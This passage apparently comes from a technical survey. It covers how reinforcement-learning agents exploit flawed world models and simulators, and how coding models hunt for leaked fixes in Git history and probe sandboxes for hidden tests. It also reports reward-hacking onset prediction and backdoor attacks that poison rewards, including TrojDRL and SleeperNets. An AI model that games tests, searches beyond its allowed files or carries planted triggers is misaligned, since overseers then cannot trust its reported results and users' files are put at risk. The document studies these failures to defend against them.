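MBPO also uses an ensemble, a group of networks trained to make the same prediction. Each network learns from a different random sample of the records, so their predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce. MBPO picks one network at random for each imagined step. If only one network predicts that a steep dive carries the drone forward, the dive will fail in most rollouts. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) extends MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the rollouts accordingly.

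Janner and colleagues conclude that short rollouts and ensembles together are enough to prevent model exploitation in their experiments. Short rollouts alone wouldn't stop the drone's dive, because the false 30 m of progress comes in the first step. But an MBPO agent keeps collecting real data, so if every network in the ensemble made the same mistake, the drone would dive in reality, crash, and add the crash to that data.

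### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

A company may prefer not to correct its model by crashing drones. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of records, so no new data will expose the model's errors. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, tackle this problem by subtracting a penalty from each imagined reward:

r̃ = r − λu.

Here *u* estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the weight of that estimate. Suppose λ = 2 and the drone's model predicts a reward of 1.0 for a dive, with an uncertainty of 0.6. The penalised reward is 1.0 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2. An ordinary move with a predicted reward of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.1 has a penalised reward of 0.5 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the drone chooses the ordinary move.

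The argument for this method starts from an exact formula for the gap between a policy's return in the model and its real return. At each imagined step, the model may put the agent in a better or worse state than it would really reach, and the gap is the discounted sum of these differences in value. Nobody knows the true values, but if *u* is never smaller than the model's error and λ is large enough, λu is at least as large as each difference. The penalised return then can't exceed the real return, so a policy with a penalised return of 60 will really earn at least 60.

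The λ that this guarantee requires can be very large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and *u* is the share of probability that the model may put on the wrong outcomes, λ has to be γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99. An uncertainty of 0.1 would then subtract 9.9 from the reward at each step, and the drone would rarely leave its recorded routes. A λ of 2 is enough for the guarantee only if the effective horizon is at most three steps. For a longer horizon, a designer who chooses 2 gets a less cautious policy but loses the guarantee.

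At about the same time, Rahul Kidambi and colleagues developed MOReL, a stricter method that ends a rollout as soon as the uncertainty passes a threshold. Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty lets the agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. Both methods are called pessimistic because they treat uncertain predictions as bad outcomes, and both can make an agent pass up a good plan only because the records contain nothing like it. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies the MOPO penalty to policies for real robots.

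Pessimism fails when the networks in an ensemble make the same wrong prediction. If the drone's records contain no steep dives, every network has to extrapolate from gentler ones, and they may all predict that a steeper dive is simply faster. The disagreement might then be only 0.05, which would leave the dive a penalised reward of 0.9, and the policy would learn to dive. An attacker who has altered the flight records could produce the same result, because all the networks would learn from the false entries. Yu and colleagues' proof rules this out by assuming that *u* never understates the error, but their working version estimates *u* from the networks' predicted variance, which may understate it. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a survey by Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), still lists uncertainty calibration as an open problem.

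### Robot policies trained in imagined video

Many robot policies are now vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Some researchers train them inside world models that generate video. The world model predicts the next frames from recent frames and the robot's next movements. Another network classifies the predicted frames as success or failure, and that label is the reward. If the video wrongly shows the gripper holding an object, the policy receives a reward for movements that would miss the object in reality.

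Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, call such errors hallucinations and limit them in several ways. They include the first frame of the episode in the model's input at every stage, which helps stop objects from drifting or disappearing in long videos. They also identify roughly when the original policy tends to fail at each task, and start some rollouts from recorded frames just before that point. The model then has to predict only the decisive part of the task, before small errors have had time to build up.

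Finally, they refresh the model. They first train it on 1,500 trajectories from the original policy, improve the policy inside the model, and collect another 1,000 trajectories with the improved policy. They then retrain the model on these and continue training the policy.

Tests of the method used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms with four suites of ten tasks. The benchmark's simulator served as the "real" environment, and every method could use 2,500 trajectories from it per suite. The policies had first learned to imitate a single demonstration of each task. WMPO, an earlier method, trains in imagined video without these precautions, while the online method learns directly from the 2,500 trajectories.

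| Success rate (%) | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 63.6 | 36.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 | 40.5 |
| Online training | 66.6 | 45.2 | 52.2 | 14.6 | 44.6 |
| WMPO | 67.8 | 65.4 | 56.6 | 13.8 | 50.9 |
| WoVR | 84.2 | 80.8 | 77.4 | 35.8 | 69.5 |

The online method's small gain shows how little a policy of this kind learns from 2,500 attempts, and doesn't mean that imagined practice beats unlimited real practice. When the policies started from many demonstrations instead of one, their initial success rate was 88.1%. WoVR raised it to about 96%, and WMPO to 92.4%.

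Jiang and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed on the Spatial and Object suites, where the full method averaged 82.5%. The average fell to 77.5% when the same amount of data came entirely from the original policy, so it matters which policy collects the data. Without the rollouts that start near critical moments, the average was 79.7%. These two losses add up to 7.8 points, about half of WoVR's lead over WMPO on the same suites. Much of the rest may come from WoVR's larger and more accurate video model.

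The training curves show the exploitation. Before the refresh, success in the imagined videos could keep rising while success on the benchmark lagged behind. Afterwards, the two agreed more closely.

The gains carried over to physical robots. On a Franka arm, average success over three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0%, compared with 64.5% for WMPO. On the AgileX Piper, a less precise arm, it rose from 15.5% to 28.9%, compared with 18.9% for WMPO. Each figure comes from 90 trials. All the tasks were done on a tabletop, and Jiang and colleagues expect errors to compound more in longer tasks or with a moving robot.

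### Running the exploit on a real robot

WoVR's second batch of data comes from whatever the improved policy happens to do. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) look for exploits deliberately. Their humanoid robot had to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. They first trained a video world model on 16.5 hours of recordings of the robot moving around and handling things without a fixed task, then trained a policy inside the model.

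The policy found ways to lift the box without grasping it. In one imagined rollout, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the box slid towards the hand even though the hand stayed well away from it.

The researchers then ran these exploiting policies on the real robot, recorded what happened, and added the recordings to the training data. They retrained the model and searched for exploits again. Seven rounds added 4.4 hours of data, about a fifth of the final total. People also explored the imagined scenes through a virtual-reality headset to find places where the predictions were poor, and the team collected more data there.

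The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 7 for a policy that imitated human demonstrations. Amigo and colleagues don't give a success rate for a policy trained in the unpatched model, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the patching contributed. In their examples, the patched model no longer makes the box jump or slide.

A policy trained in a patched model can still fail. When the researchers trained a policy with the PPO algorithm in the same model, it lifted the box in only one of ten attempts. In another task, a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a goal. The reward was flawed, as it was for the boat circling in its lagoon, and PPO at first learned to approach the cube and back away repeatedly, collecting a reward of 1 each time.

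The experiment also included a smaller world model that was often wrong. Amigo and colleagues generated eight predictions for each of 64 recorded episodes. The ratio of the predictions' spread to their error was 0.275 for the small model and 0.665 for the large one, so the small model's predictions agreed with each other far more than their accuracy justified. A penalty based on that spread would have greatly understated the risk. A policy trained with the small model alone never lifted the real box.

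Trying out an exploit is fairly safe when it only makes a robot lift an empty hand. To try out the drone's dive, the company would need a net or an expendable aircraft.

### Asking which outcome is more realistic

People can often recognise a false prediction without seeing the real outcome, such as when a world model predicts that a box will jump into a robot's hand. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses such judgements to repair a world model.

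In one scheme, a person compares two imagined moves and chooses the more realistic one. The person must judge realism rather than success. If one imagined agent reaches a maze's exit by passing through a wall and another walks around the wall, a person judging success may well prefer the first and so reinforce the exploit.

The training adjusts the model so that its own probabilities match the answers. If the model gives two outcomes the probabilities p₁ and p₂, it implies that a person will choose the first with probability

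p₁ / (p₁ + p₂).

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to passing through the wall and 0.3 to stopping in front of it. These probabilities imply a two-thirds chance that the person will find passing through more realistic. If the person chooses stopping instead, training lowers the probability of passing through relative to that of stopping.

A single comparison carries little information. In one set of tests, models that learned only from comparisons needed about a million of them to become roughly as accurate as models trained on 1,000 recorded moves. RENEW therefore starts with a trained model and collects comparisons mostly for situations where an ensemble of three networks disagrees.

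In mazes of four sizes, the original models predicted 84% to 88% of moves correctly. After 1,600 targeted comparisons, accuracy rose to between 94% and 97%, compared with 90% to 93% when the software chose the situations at random. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 100,000 comparisons about random situations made the model worse than at the start, while the same number of targeted comparisons improved it.

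In these experiments, a program that knew the true result of every move answered the questions instead of people, so the tests show what perfect answers could achieve in small puzzles. Human answers will contain mistakes, and people may not notice that a drone's predicted speed in a dive is 20% too high. RENEW also selects its questions based on disagreement among its three networks, so its questions may rarely cover a mistake that all three share.

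Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction errors and uncertainty, but didn't train a new policy in the repaired models. A model with 95% accuracy still mispredicts one move in twenty, and a policy that searches for the shortest way out of a maze may need only one remaining error that lets it pass through a wall.

### Scoring each imagined clip

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, leave the world model unchanged and reduce the reward for clips that are probably false. They replay recorded movements in the world model and compare the generated video with the real recording, using measures of depth, motion, visual content and image quality. A detector network learns to predict the resulting hallucination score *H*, which ranges from 0 to 1, from the generated clip and the robot's movements. During policy training, no real recording is available for comparison, so the detector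 supplies the score. The reward becomes

R̂ = (1 − αH)R,

where α sets the strength of the reduction.

In a small test of the detector, people labelled 50 clips and judged 18 of them to contain hallucinations. Given one hallucinated clip and one faithful clip, the detector scored the hallucinated one higher 94% of the time, with an uncertainty range of 86% to 99%. Ranking the clips by image quality alone was right only 31% of the time, worse than guessing, so a sharp picture is no evidence that the prediction is right.

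On the Spatial, Goal and Object suites of LIBERO, HaWMPO averaged 63.7% success, compared with 60.9% for WoVR and 48.7% before reinforcement learning. But Chen and colleagues ran WoVR without refreshing its model, so they didn't test the full method. With α = 0.3, the hallucination score helped on Spatial and slightly on Object, but lowered success on Goal from 64.0% to 61.6%. Raising α to 1 brought Goal to 66.2%. On a real humanoid, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for WoVR and 27 for the original policy, but these differences are too small to be conclusive.

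The formula gives only limited protection. With α = 0.3, a false success with a score of 0.8 still receives a reward of 0.76. If the policy can produce that false success every time, it gets more reward than it would from honest attempts that succeed 70% of the time. With α = 1, the false success receives only 0.2. The formula can't make a false success worse than an honest failure, whereas the MOPO penalty can push a reward below zero.

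### What each method needs

The methods differ most in what a designer has to supply.

| Method | New real data | Estimate of model error | Human judgement of predictions | New policy training after a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPO, Janner and colleagues | Throughout training | Not needed as a score; the ensemble varies the predictions | No | Yes, repeatedly |
| MOPO, Yu and colleagues | None | Essential, and must not be too low | No | No repair |
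| WoVR, Jiang and colleagues | 1,000 trajectories per LIBERO suite | No | No | Yes, after one refresh |
| Patching, Amigo and colleagues | 4.4 hours on the humanoid | No | Some, through a headset | Yes, over seven rounds |
| RENEW, Bhamidipaty and colleagues | None | Used to choose the questions | Essential, but only simulated so far | No |
| HaWMPO, Chen and colleagues | None | Essential | Only to check the detector | No repair |

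The last column matters because a repair removes only the exploits already found, and the policy may find others in the next round of training. Amigo and colleagues tested this most directly. They kept looking for exploits in the patched model, then tried the final policy on a real robot. They report how much data each round added, but not whether exploits became harder to find. WoVR's policy also did well after further training in the refreshed model, but the model was refreshed only once.

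HaWMPO's policy trained against the detector for 200 steps and still improved on the benchmark, so it didn't simply learn to fool the detector. But the 50 labelled clips don't test the detector on movements a policy chose because they score well, and with longer training the policy could find hallucinations that the detector misses.

For the drone, the choice depends largely on whether the company can afford real test flights. If it can, flying the policy that performs best in the model and retraining the model on the results will expose mistakes that all the models in an ensemble share, which comparing those models can't reveal. Otherwise, the company has to rely on an error estimate or on people's judgement, and both are least reliable for manoeuvres that nobody has recorded or seen.

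## How do accidental bugs in a training environment become learned behaviour?

A company that can't afford enough test flights might write its simulator by hand instead of learning a world model from flight records. A simulator that follows the laws of physics can handle manoeuvres nobody has recorded, because those laws hold in a steep dive as well as in level flight. But programmers make errors and leave things out, and an agent is likely to run into both the errors and the omissions during training.

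### Why training finds rare bugs

Suppose an agent triggers a certain bug by chance once in 10 million steps on average. A programmer who tries the simulator for 10,000 steps has a 0.1% chance of seeing it, and even a test of 10 million steps would miss it 37% of the time. But training can run for a billion steps, in which the bug would turn up about 100 times.

A hundred odd steps in a billion would do little harm if training gave every step the same weight. But training repeats whatever paid. One common method for language models, called GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward *r* with the rest of the group:

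a = (r − group average) / group standard deviation.

Attempts with a positive *a* become more likely, in proportion to its size. Suppose that 15 of 16 attempts fail and earn 0, while one triggers a bug and earns 1. The exploit then has *a* ≈ 3.9, and each failure has *a* ≈ −0.26. If eight of the other attempts had succeeded honestly, the exploit and each honest success would have had *a* ≈ 0.88. The bug therefore gets the most reinforcement on tasks that the agent can't yet do.

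Each update that reinforces the exploit also makes the next discovery of it more likely. If the exploit's frequency doubled with every update, it would rise from one in ten million to one in two in about 22 updates. Real growth is less regular because many early updates contain no example of the exploit.

Another reason people are poor at finding such bugs when they test a simulator by hand is that few would push a ramp into a corner over and over at slightly different angles. Dharna and colleagues point out that designers expect an agent to do a task roughly as a person would, so they leave many constraints unwritten.

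### Box surfing and vanishing ramps

In a 2020 experiment at OpenAI, two teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable blocks, ramps and walls. In the first version the playground had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then put walls around the playground and added a penalty for going beyond them.

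The teams then developed the kind of play the researchers had hoped for. Hiders wedged blocks into doorways and locked them in place, and seekers used ramps to climb over the walls. After more training, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, jump onto the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This "box surfing" works because the simulator lets an agent apply a force to itself whether or not it is touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box can drag it along while holding it, which a person couldn't do.

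The hiders also found a bug. If they pushed a ramp into a corner of the playground at the right angle, it passed through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Physics engines typically move objects in small time steps and push them apart when they overlap, so an object that gets far enough into a wall within one step may be pushed out on the far side.

Dharna and colleagues describe a fix for the running away but none for the surfing or the ramps, though the causes suggest some. A designer could counter the surfing by allowing the force only while the agent's feet are on the floor, and the ramp trick by using shorter time steps or thicker walls. Each fix would address only one exploit, and in a contest between two teams, closing off one way to win increases the incentive to find another.

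Learning can also exploit a fix. An earlier collection of such cases, by Joel Lehman and colleagues (2020), includes a 2001 experiment with computer programs that copied themselves and mutated. As Dharna and colleagues retell it, the researchers wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy faster, so they tested each mutant separately and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved not to copy when they received the test's inputs, and to copy as fast as they could otherwise.

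### Letting another program do the fighting

The StarCraft agents that let enemy shields grow back exploited a bonus for damage. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about a different exploit on the same benchmark, from early experiments without that bonus. The agents' rewards kept rising, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched some battles, they saw the agents leave the area where the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in program then took over the units and played fairly well.

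The agents' side really did better, so the score was accurate and rewarded the right thing. The flaw was in the link between the game and the training software. The exploit was much easier to find than the intended solution because leaving the area takes one simple movement, while winning a battle takes precise control of several units at once. The developers changed the software at that link so that the built-in program could no longer intervene.

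They could instead have kept the boundary and subtracted a penalty whenever the built-in program took over. This might have worked as well, but only if the penalty was large enough. If a win gave a reward of 1 and the built-in program won 70% of battles, a penalty of 0.2 would still have left an expected reward of 0.5 for leaving, so agents that won only 40% of their own battles would have continued to leave. Changing the boundary removes that option regardless of the rewards and win rates.

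### Items that were never made

OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools that help them get better materials. The agent first learned to imitate people from a large collection of online videos, then practised by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each new item in its inventory.

If a player clicks an item in Minecraft's recipe book and closes the inventory before the game has laid out the ingredients, the item appears in the inventory even though the player hasn't made it. The game doesn't record that the player crafted anything, and the item is useless. But the reward program counted it, so the agent learned to collect rewards for crafting tables it didn't have. Without a real table it couldn't make a wooden pickaxe, which it needed for everything later. The researchers suspect this was the main reason the agent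 failed to learn even the steps leading up to a pickaxe.

The glitch caused no trouble when they started from a second model, which had imitated only the first few minutes of people's games. In those minutes players nearly always make a table and some simple tools, so this model was already good at it. A made-up example shows why that could matter. Suppose a table earns 1 and the tools that follow earn another 8 in total. The fake table always works and earns 1. An attempt at a real one succeeds half the time, and the agent then goes on to make the tools with probability *q*. The real table has an expected reward of

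0.5 × (1 + 8q),

which is more than 1 only if *q* is above 12.5%. An agent that can already make the later tools loses by faking the table, while a beginner gains. Dharna and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, that an agent will give up the glitch once it reaches the later rewards often enough.

The NetHack agent, by contrast, was skilled enough to find a trick that weaker agents never found. Skill can help an agent find a bug but can also make the bug less worth exploiting, and which effect is larger depends on the task. In Minecraft, a reward based on the game's own record of crafted items would have removed the incentive for both beginners and experts.

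### Outside the simulator

An exploit learned in training works in the real environment only if that environment has the same flaw, and often it doesn't. A drone that has learned to fly through simulated walls will crash into a real one, and an agent that has learned to ride a box by pushing against the air could not ride a real box that way. The agent may also lack the skill its scores seemed to show. The StarCraft agents that left the field had hardly learned to fight, so they would probably have lost without the built-in program.

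In other cases the exploit also works in the real environment. Researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network in simulation to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a reactor that holds extremely hot gas in place with magnets. On the real machine the network kept the gas stable for two seconds, which the physicists had doubted was possible. It did this partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the network had found a new control strategy but asked the team never to use it again.

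The training had included no penalty for strain. The real coils responded much as the simulation predicted, so the measurements used in the reward showed no problem, and a person who knew the machine had to notice it.

Some surprising solutions don't depend on bugs. Simulations of walking robots usually restart when the robot's body drops below a certain height. In one experiment that Dharna and colleagues report, researchers removed this rule and rewarded a humanoid for finding gaits that differed in how long each foot touched the ground. They had assumed that the robot couldn't move while keeping both feet off the ground almost all the time. The robot fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, holding its hands and torso in the air. The collection by Lehman and colleagues includes a similar case, in which a six-legged robot turned upside down. Neither movement breaks the laws of physics,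 so a real robot might manage it if the friction were right.

### Three ways to check a simulator

Engineers have three common methods for narrowing the gap between a simulator and reality. Each finds only some bugs, and none was designed to find them.

Domain randomisation changes the simulator's settings before every episode. For the delivery drone, it might draw new values for the wind, the drone's weight and the motor delay. The policy then needs a high average return across all these versions, so it can't rely on a detail that holds in only a few of them.

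Suppose a drone simulator checks for collisions every 0.05 seconds. At 5 m/s the drone moves 25 cm between checks, so it can be in front of a 20 cm wall at one check and behind it at the next. If the simulator is perfectly repeatable, the policy can learn to start its approach from the right spot and get through every time. With random gusts it can't control the timing, so it gets through on only about one attempt in five. If the reward is 100 for passing through the wall, 90 for flying round it and 0 for crashing, the policy will fly round. The drone would have to exceed 40 m/s before trying to pass through the wall had a higher expected reward than flying round it.

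If the programmers forgot to make glass solid, varying the wind, weight and motor delay doesn't help, because every version of the simulator contains the same mistake. Varying the walls' materials doesn't necessarily help either. If the drone's camera shows what a wall is made of, the policy can learn to go round brick and straight through glass. Domain randomisation works against exploits that need exact conditions the agent can't observe, but it does nothing about a flaw that all the versions share and little about one that the agent can recognise.

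System identification means fitting the simulator's settings to recordings of the real system. Engineers look for the values ξ that minimise

Σₜ ‖measured stateₜ − simulated stateₜ(ξ)‖².

The learner in King and colleagues' car suspension experiment did this when it estimated the matrices A and B. The method can correct a wrong value for the drone's weight or air resistance, but it can't make glass solid, because no value of either setting would do that. It also uses only situations that somebody has recorded, and a company is unlikely to have many recordings of drones hitting windows. If the simulator leaves something out, the fit may hide the omission. For example, if the simulator has no wind, flights recorded in a steady headwind would make the estimated air resistance too high.

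Real-world testing exposes exploits that fail outside the simulator, provided the tests include a situation in which the policy uses them. If a policy's flaw causes a crash once in 1,000 flights, 100 test flights have a 90% chance of missing it. A hundred flights without a crash rule out, with 95% confidence, only crash rates above about 3%. An exploit that also works in reality may pass any number of tests, as the tokamak controller's did until somebody looked at which coils it was using.

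The table applies the three methods to some of the flaws described above.

| Flaw | Domain randomisation | System identification | Real-world testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ramp passes through the wall at one exact angle | Likely to help if the positions and shapes vary in ways the agents can't observe | Misses it unless somebody records ramps hitting corners | Reveals it |
| Agents can push themselves along in mid-air | Misses it | Could reveal it if the recordings include jumps | Reveals it |
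| The reward ignores strain on the coils | Misses it | Misses it | Reveals it only if somebody measures the strain |

### When the environment is a code repository

For a language model that writes software, the training environment is a repository, meaning a project's files and a record of their earlier versions. The designers usually take a real bug that developers have already fixed, restore the project to its state before the fix, and give the model a description of the problem. The reward depends on whether the model's code passes hidden tests that fail without the fix and pass with it.

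Restoring the earlier state may leave the official repair on the disk, where a single command can display it. Git, the most common program for tracking versions, stores every saved version as a snapshot with links to the versions before it. A branch name is only a label that points to one snapshot. If a designer copies the whole project and moves the label back, the later snapshots stay in storage until Git cleans up. By default, the cleanup keeps recent snapshots and any still listed in Git's log of earlier label positions. Copies of the repair can also remain in folders where the project was once built or installed.

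In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the Qwen language model on a mixture of software, terminal and office tasks, and found that models exploited such leftovers. On one task, a model used Git to display the repair and then changed its own copy of the function to match. On another, it copied finished code from a leftover build folder into the folder where it was supposed to write its own. On a third, it took the code from a parallel source folder and had to fix several import errors before the code would run.

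In one early training run, the model recovered a solution in 12.33% of all attempts at CodeWorld tasks, which ask it to add a whole feature to a project. Among the attempts that earned a reward, the share was 42.84%, so an attempt that recovered a solution was about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as one that didn't. This is unsurprising, because the tasks were hard. When the researchers screened them with another Qwen model, it failed all eight attempts on about 83% of the tasks. When nearly every other attempt in a group fails, the few that find the answer stand out strongly.

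The tests in these cases gave accurate results. The copied code worked, and it would have satisfied a customer who only wanted the repair. But the designers wanted to train a model that can write repairs, and copying doesn't work on an unsolved bug because the project's history doesn't yet contain a fix.

To remove the leaks, Zhang and colleagues deleted the revealing history, the build folders, the installed copies and the parallel source folders. They also restored the test files before scoring, so that a model couldn't raise its score by editing them. They don't report how often models looked for solutions in the cleaned environment.

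In their office tasks, another language model judged part of the work, so the reward didn't depend only on the state of the environment. The scoring was too lenient towards incorrectly formatted tool commands, which the software rejects without running. At training step 93, one attempt received full marks although the software had rejected 90 commands in 144 turns. Two steps later, the model had almost lost the ability to use its tools, with rejected commands appearing in all 256 attempts in the batch and affecting 94.3% of turns.

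The researchers resumed training from the model saved at step 70 and subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every formatting error. Performance declined again by step 146. They resumed from step 130 with shorter limits on each attempt, and training collapsed at step 187. Finally, they resumed from step 170 with a rule that ended an attempt at the first malformed command and gave it a reward of zero, and training remained stable until at least step 270. Each time they had to restore an earlier model as well as change the rules, because correcting the environment doesn't undo what a model has already learned.

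### Looking for answers that aren't there

A model that has learned to find leaked solutions may keep looking for them after the leaks are gone. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested this on 20 tasks from three large open-source projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler collection LLVM. Gui removed all later history, blocked the internet and gave the models read-only access to the files. Each model ran three times per task and had to propose a repair plan.

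The main test covered eight models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and its Flash version, Kimi K2.7 Code, Kimi K3, MiMo V2.6 Flash, and MiniMax M2.7 and M3.1 Flash. Nearly all of them tried to get the answer from somewhere. Gui sorts the attempts by severity:

- Low: looking for later versions on other branches, or trying to download the repair.
- High: searching Git's internal storage for snapshots that no label points to.
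- Critical: searching the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the project or for hidden tests, or probing the limits of the sandbox, the closed-off area in which the model runs.

Gui doesn't count ordinary browsing of a project's history, or a model's memory of a repair that it saw in training.

The models typically started with honest work and began to search when they got stuck. Two of the 20 tasks produced no attempts, and both were easy: correcting a malformed email address in a copyright notice and adding a missing label for an image format. Both MiniMax models showed at least one of the listed behaviours on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Kimi K2.7 Code did so on only one of the ten, a build failure where Gui considers looking through the installed packages normal engineering. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui tested separately for comparison, did so only on that same task out of all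 20. Gui reports which behaviours appeared for each model and task, not how often, and doesn't rank the models. The study includes no GPT or Qwen models.

In one run, DeepSeek had to fix a timing error in the Linux kernel. The model reasoned that it was probably taking a benchmark test, that such tests often copy a repository at an old version, and that the repair might still be there. It looked at the copy's source, then widened its search: it looked for unlabelled snapshots, tried to reach the Linux website and searched the disk for stored packages. Then it gave up and settled on its own plan. In another run, GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that FFmpeg's developers had already repaired the bug it was working on. It tried to download their code, checked that the connection was blocked, looked for other branches and then worked out a solution from the code it had.

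Gui interprets the searching as a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked their answers. *MACO-RL* supports part of this account, since it shows a leaky environment rewarding the same behaviour. But Gui didn't compare models trained with and without leaks, and the searching could have other sources. Software developers often check whether a newer version of a project already fixes their problem, and models may have learned this habit from the many developers' writings they were trained on. Gui acknowledges that newer history can be present for legitimate reasons and therefore rates this kind of search as the least serious. Imitation of developers is a weaker explanation for a model searching the whole disk or remarking that it is probably taking a test.

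Cleaning the environment thus made the searches useless but didn't stop them. More training in a clean environment wouldn't necessarily stop them either. If GLM-5.3 Flash had been in training and its final solution had passed the tests, the whole attempt would have earned full reward, and the update would have reinforced the failed searches along with the successful analysis. Training would discourage the searches only if they used up time or steps that the model needed for its work. Gui also cites an audit in which blocking the network didn't stop such attempts, although telling the model which sources were off limits reduced them.

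The habit can do harm even when there is nothing to find. In Gui's sandbox, a search of the whole disk reached only a nearly empty container. On a developer's own computer, the same commands would reach the home directory, other projects and stored passwords.

### Predicting when an exploit takes over

In *SIMHACK*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) consider it increasingly difficult to find every loophole before training starts, as models become more capable and environments more complex. They cite as an example the hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, which METR investigated in an August 2026 report. Developers can also run a detector during training and penalise the exploits it finds, but this can teach a model to hide them. Deng and colleagues instead try to predict how long a model can train before a known exploit takes over, so that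 developers can choose a safer training plan or stop in time.

They define the onset as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts use the exploit. To study it, they trained small Qwen3 models on programming puzzles in 325 runs, using two loopholes they knew about in advance. In one, the instructions mention a function that will test the solution but don't show it, so the model can write its own version that always passes. In the other, the model can see a few example tests and write code that returns just those answers. An attempt earns 0.5 if the code runs and another 3 if it passes either the real tests or the loophole's weaker check.

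A model that used the exploit more often at the start didn't always reach the onset sooner. The timing also depended on the order of the puzzles, the learning rate and the number of attempts per puzzle, and it varied between repeated runs of the same plan. More attempts per puzzle generally made the onset earlier. If a model uses an exploit in 1% of its attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of containing at least one example, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance.

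Starting with easy puzzles, a common practice, also led to an earlier onset of the exploit than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order groups the hard puzzles late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the exploit. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a lone exploit got a push of 3.9 when all other attempts failed, but only 0.88 when half the group had succeeded honestly.

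SimHack, their prediction program, doesn't run a language model. For each puzzle it keeps three probabilities: that an attempt is correct, uses the exploit, or does neither. At each step it draws some imaginary attempts, B, from the current probabilities S, and then updates them according to

S_new ∝ α(B) · S + β(B).

The factor α strengthens or weakens tendencies the model already has. The term β adds new tendencies, including ones that spread from one puzzle to others. The working version applies a rule of this form to the log-odds. SimHack estimates α and β from a few real training runs and can then simulate a new plan many times with little compute.

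Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new plans. Its predictions of the typical onset were off by 11.3% on average. Estimating the typical onset from five real runs of the plan in question gave an error of 23.5%, because the onset varies so much from run to run. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, where 1 would mean that SimHack had put the eight plans in exactly the right order.

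They then used SimHack to choose four new orders for the puzzles. In real training, the onset of the exploit came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, so the models could train almost twice as long before it began. The models also solved 4.7% more puzzles honestly before the onset, in relative terms. The exploit still eventually became dominant, so a developer would need to stop training before then or close the loophole.

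SimHack can also identify the puzzles from which an exploit is most likely to spread. When the tests were the visible examples, many early attempts were wrong programs that happened to pass. Programs that listed the expected answers were much rarer, but they eventually dominated. The three puzzles that SimHack ranked highest had all produced such programs. One, written for a problem about colouring a grid, returned the right number for three grid sizes and zero for every other size.

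All of this requires earlier runs in which the exploit occurred and a detector that recognises it. If nobody has noticed a bug, its use is not labelled in the records, so SimHack would count it as a legitimate success or an ordinary failure. Fitting the program to small models saves money, but small models may never find a bug that a larger one would. Records from the earlier NetHack agents, for instance, would not have revealed the hallucination trick.

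## Can a simulator be altered on purpose to implant hidden behaviour?

The hide-and-seek and Minecraft agents exploited accidental flaws, but a simulator's supplier can also add a flaw on purpose to teach a drone a particular behaviour. A company that trains its drone in somebody else's simulator therefore has to trust the supplier to be honest as well as careful.

The usual aim is to implant a backdoor, so that the policy takes a certain action a⁺ whenever it observes the attacker's trigger. At all other times the policy should do its job as well as an honestly trained one, so that nobody has a reason to investigate. If δ(s) is the state *s* with the trigger added, and V(s) is the discounted return a policy can expect from *s*, the two aims are

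π(a⁺ | δ(s)) ≈ 1 and V_backdoored(s) ≈ V_honest(s).

For the delivery drone, the trigger might be a red cross on a roof, and the action might be to descend. A hundred test flights over roofs without red crosses would not reveal this hidden behaviour.

### Attacks that change the reward

TrojDRL, which Panagiota Kiourti and colleagues introduced in 2019, was one of the first such attacks on reinforcement learning. The attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the agent's observations during training. The attacker then changes the agent's reward to +1 if it responds with the chosen action and to −1 if it doesn't.

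*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea) proves with two small examples that a fixed bribe can be too small or too large. Suppose the drone sees the trigger at take-off, and the attacker wants it to switch off its motors for good. Obeying earns 1 and nothing afterwards. Ignoring the trigger earns −1 but lets the drone make a delivery worth about 90, so a drone with γ = 0.99 will ignore it. A much larger bribe might work, but an agent may then choose a slow route to its goal because it meets the trigger more often on the way, which worsens its ordinary performance.

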